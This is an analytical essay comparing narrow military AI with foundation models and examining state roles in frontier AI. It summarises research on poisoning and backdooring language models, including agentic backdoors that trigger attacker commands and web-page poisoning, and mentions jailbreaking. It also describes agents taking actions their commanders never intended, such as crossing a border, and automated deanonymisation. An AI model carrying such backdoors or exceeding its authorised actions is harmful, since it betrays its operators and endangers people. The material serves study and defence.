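# Foundation models and narrow AI in military use, and the role of states in frontier AI development

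## Narrow military AI, foundation models and the degrees of state involvement

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in images, plan the movement of supplies, steer drones and draft reports. Military use of AI predates the current boom. In the early 1990s the US military fielded the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a transport-planning program, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to pick out objects in drone video. That same year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces how the transformer led to general-purpose models that a military can adapt to many uses, and to governments' increasing reliance on the handful of private companies that supply them.

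A narrow military AI system is trained for a single military task, such as detecting vehicles in drone video or guiding a munition. A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The most capable foundation models at a given time are called frontier models. Militaries use both narrow systems and foundation models for ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), the work of finding and tracking targets.

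Both narrow AI and foundation models can also be part of a decision-support system, software that gives commanders analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. The programs that Israel used in Gaza to propose targets are an example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that such tools must support human decisions and never replace them. The type of model does not determine how much the machine decides, since a narrow system can steer a missile without supervision and a foundation model can draft a memo for officers to check.

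### One task, built two ways

Suppose a brigade wants to find armoured vehicles in video from its reconnaissance drones. The methods and measures in this example are the ones engineers use.

To build a narrow detector, a team collects drone video, and people draw a labelled box around each vehicle. The video need not be secret. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a test set of 18,421 frames from videos on Telegram, X and YouTube, with the vehicles sorted into heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. During training, the network proposes boxes, and a program compares them with the human labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The team then tests the network on labelled video that was kept out of training.

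Suppose this held-back video contains 1,000 armoured vehicles. The detector marks 1,200 objects, and 900 of them are real armoured vehicles. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it found, is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its marks that were right, is 900/1,200, or 75 per cent. Each mark has a confidence score, and the brigade can raise the minimum score it accepts, which cuts false alarms but usually means more missed vehicles. Engineers summarise this trade-off as average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Averaging it over all classes of object gives mean average precision (mAP), as *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains for a detector of camouflaged vehicles.

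For target detection, the training data matter more than the software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of people, cars, T-72 tanks and other vehicles filmed in France and Norway. The best average precision was 29.3 per cent. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. Some of the low scores resulted from the scoring method, since a detector could find a tank but score lower because its box left out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues still concluded that a capable military detector needs military training data. None of the detectors they tested had been trained on such data, so the scores are a lower bound on what a purpose-built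 system can do.

A brigade could not build a foundation model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer gathers text, images and other data from across the internet and pretrains a network on them for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data, can happen at this stage or much later, and a military can do it with its own data.

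The brigade's cheapest option is to prompt the model with a batch of frames and a written instruction to mark every armoured vehicle, state its position and write a one-page report. It can also add reference documents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes such a system, built for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force on a workstation with no internet connection. The software splits the air force's manuals into passages, retrieves the 20 closest to an analyst's question, reranks them and passes at most five to the model, so the analyst can trace each answer to its source.

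The brigade can also connect the model to tools such as a map, a database of earlier sightings, or the drone's controls. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with limited human input. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, NAVER Cloud's Drone AI Team (2026) had ten general models fly drones. One small model failed all the simulated tasks at first, but after fine-tuning on drone data it succeeded in 31 per cent of them and beat the frontier models in real flight. Such fine-tuning makes a general model somewhat narrower, so the border between the two types is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

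General models have quickly become better at detecting objects. In *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), published in May 2025, specialist detectors still outperformed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mixed collection of images. By March 2026, in *DetPO* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro with tuned prompts scored 26.4 mAP on 20 image sets, against 17.2 for the best specialist. Neither result settles the brigade's choice, because those specialists were not trained specifically for the task, as a purpose-built detector is. Small objects seen from above were still hard for general models in the spring of 2026. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the highest model score on one set of drone images, at 52 per cent, about 10 points below people.

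### What testers can find out beforehand

The detector takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output, so the brigade can write its test plan before the software arrives. The brigade can then measure recall and precision separately in snow, at dusk, under tree cover and at different altitudes, and reject the software if any figure is too low.

Those figures hold only for conditions like the ones in the test. The US Department of Defense, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that machine-learning systems can be brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a very different output. This applies to narrow detectors as much as to chatbots. A trained network may fail at scattered points well inside its normal range, unlike an aircraft, whose performance mostly changes smoothly up to known limits. The department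 therefore wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately from the average, and red teams to hunt for failures between the planned test points.

The brigade can run the same 1,000-vehicle detection test on the general model, but the score will depend on the prompt as well as the model. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested detectors that look for whatever objects a user names in text. One of them found almost nothing in aerial images when the prompt listed all 80 object types. Its combined score for precision and recall rose about fifteenfold when the prompt named only the types present in each image, which a brigade searching for hidden tanks would not know in advance.

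The written report is very difficult to test in advance. If the model leaves out a vehicle or invents one, a checker can catch the error by comparing the report with the labelled video. But if the model writes that a parked column is preparing to attack, the labels can't be used to check the claim. Soldiers will also ask the model for other things, such as a route or a translation. The Department of Defense notes that testers of generative AI may have to find out which other tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one, and describes the testing discipline as being in its infancy. Models can also be inconsistent. When Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day, the suggestions changed for no apparent reason, though Copilot was using GPT-4 Turbo, now an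 old model.

An army can regain some certainty about a general model's output by freezing the model version and the prompt and by requiring answers in a form with fixed fields, but it then loses some of the flexibility it wanted from a general model.

### Five kinds of risk

Boulanin (2025) argues in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that generative AI mostly worsens dangers that diplomats have long discussed for autonomous weapons, and creates few fundamentally new ones. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the danger in question, and the debate often treats five different dangers as one.

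An error is a wrong output in ordinary use, such as when a detector marks a civilian bus as a troop carrier or a report places a military column in the wrong village. According to *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a well-known cause is using a system in a setting that differs from its training data.

In hostile manipulation, an opponent deliberately causes a system to fail. Narrow systems are vulnerable to this. *ARMOR* (2026), for example, deals with patches that help a car evade an aerial detector by lowering the detector's confidence. Foundation models can be attacked in more ways. Boulanin lists jailbreaking, which means using crafted inputs to get round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data. Data poisoning is a particular worry for models that learn from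 the open internet.

Escalation means that a conflict grows faster or further than the people in charge intended. It can happen even when all of an AI system's outputs are correct. Boulanin is concerned that faster operations leave commanders less time to think and make them more dependent on the machine's advice. A very good detector that supplies targets for strikes can have this effect, and so can a model that recommends what to do next.

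Military AI capabilities can spread to other actors. Mishra and colleagues point out that small states can now license foundation models they could never afford to build, and that armed groups can obtain openly released ones. Narrow systems can also spread to some degree. Anyone can download the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, and a volunteer with enough time could collect combat video from Telegram.

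An AI agent can take actions that its commander did not intend. For example, an agent told to keep a column of vehicles in view might fly its drone across a border that nobody ordered it to cross, even if it has identified every vehicle correctly. Boulanin describes this as a plan that departs from the commander's intent. A detector that only draws boxes around objects cannot do this. If a detector is connected to a munition, it can cause a strike on the wrong vehicle, but that is an identification error, and the remedy is a better detector or a person who checks its output. The remedy for unintended action by an agent lies more in limiting what it can access and control.

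### Compared with what?

To decide whether to buy a system, an army needs to know how much benefit and risk it would add compared with the best available alternative for the same task, whether another system or a human team. A list of the system's dangers helps little with this decision, because the army will do the task some other way if it doesn't buy the system.

In the brigade example, analysts watching the video unaided find 850 of the 1,000 vehicles, then spend forty minutes writing the report. The narrow detector finds 900. A general model finds 880 and drafts the report in two minutes. Compared with the unaided analysts, the general model finds 30 more vehicles and saves most of the forty minutes. Compared with the detector and an analyst writing the report, it finds 20 fewer vehicles and saves only the writing time that remains after someone checks the draft. Using the detector to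 find the vehicles and the general model to write the report may beat all the other arrangements. Added risk also depends on the comparison. If tired analysts mistake buses for troop carriers as often as the machine does, the machine's mistakes still do real harm but don't add risk.

Published work seldom asks whether language models improve on existing methods. Johansson and Riihonen considered this for logistics and found it unclear whether language models offer any substantial benefit over long-established stock-management software. Dantas and colleagues began by measuring human performance. Four Brazilian analysts took a ten-question test on their manual and averaged 8 out of 10 in 26.5 minutes, while the offline system also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7. The study had yet to compare analysts writing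 reports with and without the system, which is the comparison that matters most for the brigade.

### Five roles for a government

The brigade's general model comes from a private firm, and the state can stand in quite different relations to that firm.

| Role | What the government does | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Pays for products and leaves the firm to run itself | In the early 1960s the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo programme took most of the integrated circuits that US firms made |
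| Overseer | Sets rules and inspects | From 1863 federal examiners went through the books of privately owned US national banks |
| Gatekeeper over releases | Decides whether, when or to whom a firm may release a product | Until 1996 US firms needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption software abroad |
| Part-owner | Holds shares and has some say in decisions | In 1914 Britain bought 51 per cent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company |
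| Owner or operator | Owns the facilities or directs the work | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a US federal commission ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it |

A government can hold several of these roles at once, and its formal role may not show who runs the operation. Britain had a majority stake in Anglo-Persian and two directors with a veto, but the company's managers continued to run the business. The US government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, while General Electric operated them. People who write about AI use two looser terms. Soft nationalization means that a government increases its control over private firms through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. Hard nationalization means that a government takes ownership or direct command of AI development.

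A state's wish to control a technology depends partly on the technology's military value. Britain invested in oil because the Royal Navy was switching its ships from coal, and Congress put fissile material under federal ownership a year after Hiroshima. Military value therefore links two questions about AI that people usually argue separately. The first is how the risks and benefits of foundation models for militaries compare with those of systems built for one task. The second is whether governments are likely to direct, control or own frontier AI development, which private firms now lead. If a frontier model adds little to what a good detector and a competent analyst already do, the defence case for taking over its maker is weak. The case is stronger if the model adds a great deal, but it is still not conclusive. The integrated circuit was indispensable to American missiles, yet the US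 government kept buying it rather than taking over the firms that made it.

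## The case that narrow systems give more military benefit at less risk

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that militaries may need to keep commercial foundation models out of their systems. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US policy think tank, and Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, which runs the messaging app. In their view, the policy debate had focused on whether a chatbot could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and had overlooked the AI that militaries were already using for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

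Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a model built for a specific military purpose does its task better than a general one. In their account, commercial models contain personal data that can help an adversary watch a population and pick targets from it. Military standards require a record of everything that goes into a system, and nobody can supply one for a commercial model. Without that record, adversaries can tamper with training data or plant hidden behaviour. Anyone who sees enough of a model's answers can also extract some of its training data. They add that a state could train a foundation model for military use only, but that model would still make errors and could still leak data. They conclude that the dangers may be out of proportion to any benefit. They do not measure the benefit, so their conclusion depends heavily on the claim that purpose-built models perform better.

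### Performance on a given task

Khlaaf and colleagues support that first step with two citations, one of them a magazine article on small language models from Apple and Microsoft. Those models are very different from target-detection systems. Later evidence is mixed. The DetPO tests on images favoured a general model but did not include a purpose-built detector. Researchers have compared general and purpose-built models more directly on military text.

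Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US military doctrine and defence news. Its score on 973 multiple-choice questions rose from 72.0 to 86.0 per cent. A general model nearly four times as large scored 78.1, and GPT-5 scored 92.2. On open-ended questions, the specialised model scored 64.5 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 72.3. The comparison may favour GPT-5, because the researchers had used it to filter the questions.

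The US company EdgeRunner AI reports a better result for its own product. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned a small open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on four tests of military knowledge, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that the test could not establish which model was better. One tie was on the 142 cyber questions at medium effort, where the small model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5. The company keeps its questions secret for security reasons, so outside researchers can't repeat the work.

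Both specialists are fine-tuned foundation models. The results therefore support specialised training, but they do not support doing without a foundation model.

### Speed, size and power

The case for narrow systems is much stronger inside a weapon. Suppose a munition closes on a vehicle at 300 metres per second. A small detector that processes 30 frames a second updates the vehicle's position every 10 metres. A general model that takes two seconds to respond updates it every 600 metres, which is probably too late.

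The largest models also need a data centre. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy the data centre or cut the network, and that secrecy rules keep classified work off public networks. Alan Hickey of OpenAI, in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), expects most use of foundation models to stay in data centres because local devices lack the space and power.

General models perform worse when shrunk to fit on a field device. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on historical battles. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law of war, while small models suited to field devices had violation rates near 70 per cent. Compressing a model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, also made performance much worse. Fine-tuning can recover some of the loss on a single task, as it did in NAVER Cloud's drone tests.

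None of this applies to a headquarters that has its own servers and can wait a few minutes. The Brazilian Air Force's offline assistant runs on one workstation.

### Tasks outside the training data

Khlaaf and colleagues also state that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) repeat the claim and doubt that such models can handle novel situations in war. The claim was already doubtful when it was first made in 2024. Three months earlier, Hickey had noted that GPT-4 could navigate a map and draw a picture in typesetting code without being trained to do either.

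By 2026 the claim was wrong as stated. Gemini 3 Pro, given only tuned prompts, beat trained detectors in the DetPO tests. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an agent identified many internet users from their pseudonymous profiles, a job that takes a human investigator hours. A sceptic can reply that the training data, which outsiders can't inspect, must have contained something similar. But if every success is taken as proof of that, the claim no longer rules anything out. In a 2026 statement for AI Now, Khlaaf softened the wording, calling generative models "unlikely" to solve such tasks.

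The same statement puts the accuracy of general models at "often" 50 per cent, without naming a task. These models did far better on the doctrine questions than on small objects in drone images, so a single figure can't describe their accuracy.

Neural networks get worse in unfamiliar conditions, and this is at least as much of a problem for narrow systems as for foundation models. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, Project Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather in 2024 and 30 per cent in snow. One army's footage covers far less of the world than the internet data used to train a foundation model. The advantage of a detector trained on that footage is that the army knows what the footage contained and can decide not to rely on the detector in snow.

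### Personal data

ISTAR often involves information about who people are, where they live and whom they talk to. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that commercial models bring such information from the advertising industry into surveillance and target lists, and that adversaries can extract it simply by using the models.

Models memorise some personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an old open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of company mail in the model's training data. The researchers checked the addresses against the archive because models also invent plausible ones.

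Further training can make a model reveal more of this material, even when the new training data is harmless. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models on about 1,000 factual questions that contained no email addresses. They then asked the models for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron archive, leaving out any address that a person could guess from the name. The share that DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled rose from 15.5 to 37.0 per cent. In two smaller models, it rose from 0.5 to 5.0 per cent and from 5.0 to 13.5 per cent. Reasoning scores held steady and refusals changed little, so the usual pre-release checks would have missed the increase. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on plain doctrine might see the same effect, though the experiment covered only one archive, one kind of data and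 one training method.

Still, an old email address is very different from a target list. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that models memorise "far from all" of their training data, but it also finds that extraction remains a risk despite the safeguards on commercial products.

The work by Lermen and colleagues points to a bigger problem, because their agent searched the internet for clues and did not depend on what the model had memorised. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider taking personal data out of training sets, but that would not stop such an agent. Surveillance also does not need a foundation model. The targeting systems that Israel used in Gaza relied on personal data and, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, were not foundation models. Whittaker told Defense One, in *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, that Ukraine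 could not build such systems because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. A general model does add a real risk, because it reduces the labour needed to search through whatever data someone has.

### Traceability and poisoned data

Traceability means tracking and documenting every component of a system through development and manufacture, so that an inspector can check that nobody has compromised it. An aircraft maker can do this for a bolt, but a commercial model's components include billions of web pages and the judgments of the many workers who write sample answers and score outputs. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that one of those workers could give malicious scores. Washington Technology reported in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, voiced a similar fear about a rogue developer.

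Inspecting each stage of training separately may not be enough. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied separate attackers who tamper with different stages. In one common training sequence, two attacks worked together but neither worked alone.

Fine-tuning a foundation model does not remove the risk of tampered training data, because the new model inherits whatever was in the old one. Park and colleagues built their model specialised in US doctrine on a Chinese company's model, and the South Korean defence firm Hanwha Systems paid for most of the work. Narrow systems can also be trained on tampered data, since an enemy could post doctored combat video on Telegram so that it ends up in someone else's training set. But people can check a collection of combat footage frame by frame, which they cannot do with the internet data used to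 train a foundation model.

Khlaaf and colleagues could already cite research showing that tampering with web-scale datasets was practical. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports from that research that poisoning 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million images costs about $60. Work since their paper, much of it on backdoors, has strengthened this part of their case. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

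Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. However, the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and further training on clean data weakened a second kind of backdoor that the team tried. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant more complex behaviour in a frontier model.

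Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned the pretraining data of small models, trained the models further on clean data and turned them into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally in the victim's files. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A rarer kind of trigger worked only 10.5 per cent of the time on the largest agent. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because after pretraining the poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model 58.3 per cent.

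A tenth of a per cent of the training data was 100 million tokens (word fragments) in that experiment, while the 250 documents came to only 420,000, so it matters how much text an attacker could get in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for text that outsiders add to web pages. About 3.4 per cent of pages accept such text, 72 per cent of it survives conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that gets past the filters, which gives 0.13 per cent overall. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

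They also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent, and one ten times its size kept under 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The results may differ because one poison nudged a preference between two companies and the other taught a rule with a trigger. All these models were tiny by frontier standards, so how the risk changes at the frontier is an open question.

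Adding clean data does not reliably fix poisoned fine-tuning data, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting the poisoned data can strengthen its effect. Methods for detecting backdoors are still at an early stage. *ToxScreen* (2026) uses roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data can find the trigger. An army that rents a closed model has neither the weights nor the training data.

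An attacker could use a backdoor in a narrow detector to hide a vehicle, which is already serious, but a backdoor in an agent lets the attacker misuse everything the agent has access to.

### A foundation model for military use only

Startups were trying to build military-specific AI by March 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), but "military-specific" often means a commercial model with extra training. Khlaaf told Defense One in 2024 that companies were offering models pretrained on commercial data, not models trained purely on military data.

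Training from scratch on vetted data would make the data easier to trace and harder to poison. It would be expensive, and a smaller, cleaner training set would probably produce a weaker model. Khlaaf and colleagues add that errors would remain and that an adversary could still extract data by observing the model's outputs, which is worse when the data is secret. They are right that a military-only model would only partly solve the problem. But an adversary must see the outputs to extract the data, and few people can see them if the model runs on an isolated network. The risk returns if soldiers carry the model on laptops, which an enemy can capture.

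### How engineers assure a safety-critical system

Khlaaf and West argue more broadly in their 2025 paper that AI companies have used the idea of an arms race with China to replace established safety engineering with weaker methods that borrow its vocabulary. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who devised early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that technologists should measure risks and society should decide which to accept.

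In the traditional procedure, engineers start from a specific use in a specific setting. Public bodies set a threshold for tolerable risk. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and set requirements for preventing each one. Verification then checks that the system meets its safety specification, and validation checks that it does its job in the real setting without unacceptable risk. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

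Suppose a drone would stray across a border ten times a year if nothing stopped it, and a government will tolerate one crossing in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. An automatic cut-off must reduce crossings by a factor of 10/0.002, or 5,000, so it may fail on no more than 0.02 per cent of the occasions when the drone needs it. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level, from level 1, which allows failure on 1 to 10 per cent of occasions, to level 4, which allows it on 0.01 per cent at most. This cut-off needs level 3. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cut-off meets the 0.02 per cent limit, engineers would need about 15,000 trials without a failure.

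The best argument for narrow systems is that they are easier to test, which holds even if they are no more accurate than general models. A team testing a cut-off that compares a drone's position with a line on a map knows what counts as a trial. If a general model is instead given written orders to stay over friendly territory, the team must first decide which wordings, maps and situations are representative, and may have to start again when a new version of the model is released.

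Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now use the term "safety case" for broad claims with no numerical threshold, such as the claim that a model will not try to undermine its developer's controls. They also object to using general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit for military work. Anthropic seems to share the second concern. Washington Technology reported that an Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets.

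Narrow systems in service often fall short of the traditional standard too. The US military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, according to *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026), much longer than it has used language models. Yet a detector that misses 40 per cent of tanks in good weather would not reach level 1 if it performed a safety function with no person checking its output.

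Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard for acceptable risk, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a fair reason to set an absolute limit on some uses, but it doesn't help an army choose between a machine and an analyst when both are within the limit.

A milder response is to keep the models but supervise them more closely. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for continual testing and for senior officers who understand a system's accuracy and answer for its risks. The Pentagon has been losing the testers this requires. Khlaaf noted in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the department had cut its operational test office in half. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, question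 whether the department can still evaluate AI before deploying it.

### What rivals can tell from outside

Hickey raises a separate risk, which exists even if the models work perfectly. States judge threats partly by what their rivals build. Political scientists use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. In Hickey's view, foundation models have low distinguishability because the same model can serve a hospital or a military headquarters, and fine-tuning makes it easy to switch between the two. A rival that cannot tell which use is intended may assume it is military and build military systems of its own.

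Hickey considers what an outsider could learn from each stage of development. An outsider could learn almost nothing from algorithms and very little from training data. Compute reveals somewhat more, since large data centres are visible and few companies make the equipment for advanced chips, but the same chips can be used to model the climate or plan a war. An outsider can learn the most from military hardware. The US Aegis system can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is of little use against longer-range ones. Hickey says this limit allowed Washington to signal in 2009 that it was defending against Iran and not Russia. A more general model might learn to track the longer-range missiles too, which would make the signal less clear.

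The example also shows a limit of the argument. Russia was reassured mostly by the missiles and their range, and Hickey accepts that Aegis would need new hardware to do more. Narrow software is also hard to assess from outside, since a detector for trucks looks much like a detector for tanks. The argument is still theoretical, and Hickey offers no case in which a state misread a rival's foundation model.

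This argument is most convincing for models that stay in data centres and support planning, intelligence or weapons research. Outsiders have no visible weapon to examine, so they have to judge these models by the developer's partners. Hickey notes that a firm's choice of partners, such as the US Department of Defense, affects how others see its intentions. If a government takes closer control of an AI firm, rival governments may therefore see all of the firm's models as military, including those that help hospitals.

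## The case that general-purpose models are worth more to militaries

Armies want foundation models mainly for their flexibility, which also makes the models hard for rivals to assess. Soldiers and civilian staff spend much of their time on reports, plans, supplies, software and maintenance, and a target detector helps with almost none of it. People who favour general models say that one model can do all these jobs, as well as others that nobody planned for. Some add that a model able to understand a situation would make fewer deadly mistakes than a classifier. A few expect a future system so capable that its owner could overpower any rival.

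### One model for many jobs

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security* that general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, an accurate ship's clock made for commercial navigation, let sailors work out their longitude, and European navies soon threatened countries that had been safe from them. Pruet and colleagues see specialised AI similarly giving way to general systems. They write for OpenAI, which sells models to the US military and so has an interest in that conclusion.

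General-purpose models can save more time than narrow tools on rare tasks because they take less work to set up. Suppose a narrow tool takes 1,000 staff hours to build and test, and saves two hours per use. A general model that is already on the network takes ten hours to set up for the same task and saves one hour per use. The general model saves more time overall until the task has come up 990 times. A brigade looks for enemy vehicles every day, so a detector soon saves more time than it took to build. But the brigade may need to translate a captured repair manual or rewrite an evacuation plan after a bridge collapses only once, and nobody would build a narrow tool for that.

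Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft Copilot about a range of possible military uses and tested some of them. Copilot was best at summarising. It shortened a handbook and a mission report well, and it turned thousands of lines of transcript from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. The researchers also thought that language models could play the enemy in a wargame or the other side in negotiation training. A model's tendency to make things up may even help there, because real opponents are unpredictable too. They saw promise in using models to summarise medical notes and analyse intelligence after the event, but not to monitor events in real time. When asked about surveillance, Copilot mostly listed ordinary video and network software that had little to do with language models.

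One of these limits is out of date. Johansson and Riihonen concluded that large language models needed a regional cloud service, which would rule them out for many field operations, but the Brazilian Air Force's assistant runs offline.

Mishra and colleagues add three uses: forecasting when equipment will need maintenance, planning logistics, and designing wargames. They expect AI to speed up work on a wargame's rules, suggest strategies the players missed, and reduce the number of analysts needed to write its scenarios. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have already used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Mishra and colleagues don't measure any of these gains, though, and narrow software already forecasts stock levels and repairs quite well.

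A general model may add more by connecting tasks than by doing any one of them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes existing planning systems as fragmented and tied to particular domains, which makes it harder for commanders to see the whole situation. An officer planning a river crossing needs the engineers' data on bridges, the weather forecast, the fuel stocks and the latest sightings of enemy artillery. With narrow tools, someone has to transfer the results between programs. A general model can read all four and draft a candidate plan, which militaries call a course of action. This advantage is plausible but unproven, because there is little research on how AI fits into armies' formal planning procedures.

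Using one model for many tasks also risks repeating the same mistake across them. If the same model drafts the plan, plays the enemy in the wargame and writes the assessment, one blind spot can affect all three, and the wargame won't expose it. Separate tools, or models from different companies, are less likely to share a mistake.

### What the Pentagon says it wants

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted to use the companies' technology and staff to develop agents for a range of missions, and it gave headquarters staff access to commercial models for general use. It called its approach "commercial-first."

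In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave fuller reasons in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). Three of the strategy's seven projects together involve a wider range of work than any set of single-task tools could handle. One is to build agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is to turn technical intelligence into new weapons within hours instead of years. A third, GenAI.mil, is to give leading commercial models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff.

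The strategy also relies on the pace of commercial progress. Private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI, and the department wants to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This is a strong argument for general models, because each release can improve performance on many tasks at once and the developer pays for most of the research, while a military detector improves only when someone pays to improve it.

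The 30-day target leaves little time for safety testing. The drone's border cut-off needed 15,000 trials. To put a new general model through as many in 30 days, testers would have to run 500 a day, which is feasible in simulation but hardly feasible with real drones. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, writes in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. The strategy gives no estimate of either risk.

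In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives the purpose as combining data, improving understanding of a situation and supporting decisions. The department also credits GenAI.mil with cutting many tasks from months to days, but doesn't name any of those tasks. None of these documents compares a frontier model with a narrow system for the same job.

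### Whether context makes a system safer

A target detector labels an object by its appearance, but whether the law of war permits an attack often depends on how the object is being used. An army may attack an enemy truck carrying ammunition but not one serving as an ambulance, and a detector trained to find trucks could give both the same label. A general model could also use the radio log, the map of hospitals and the day's orders to flag the second truck as probably carrying wounded people.

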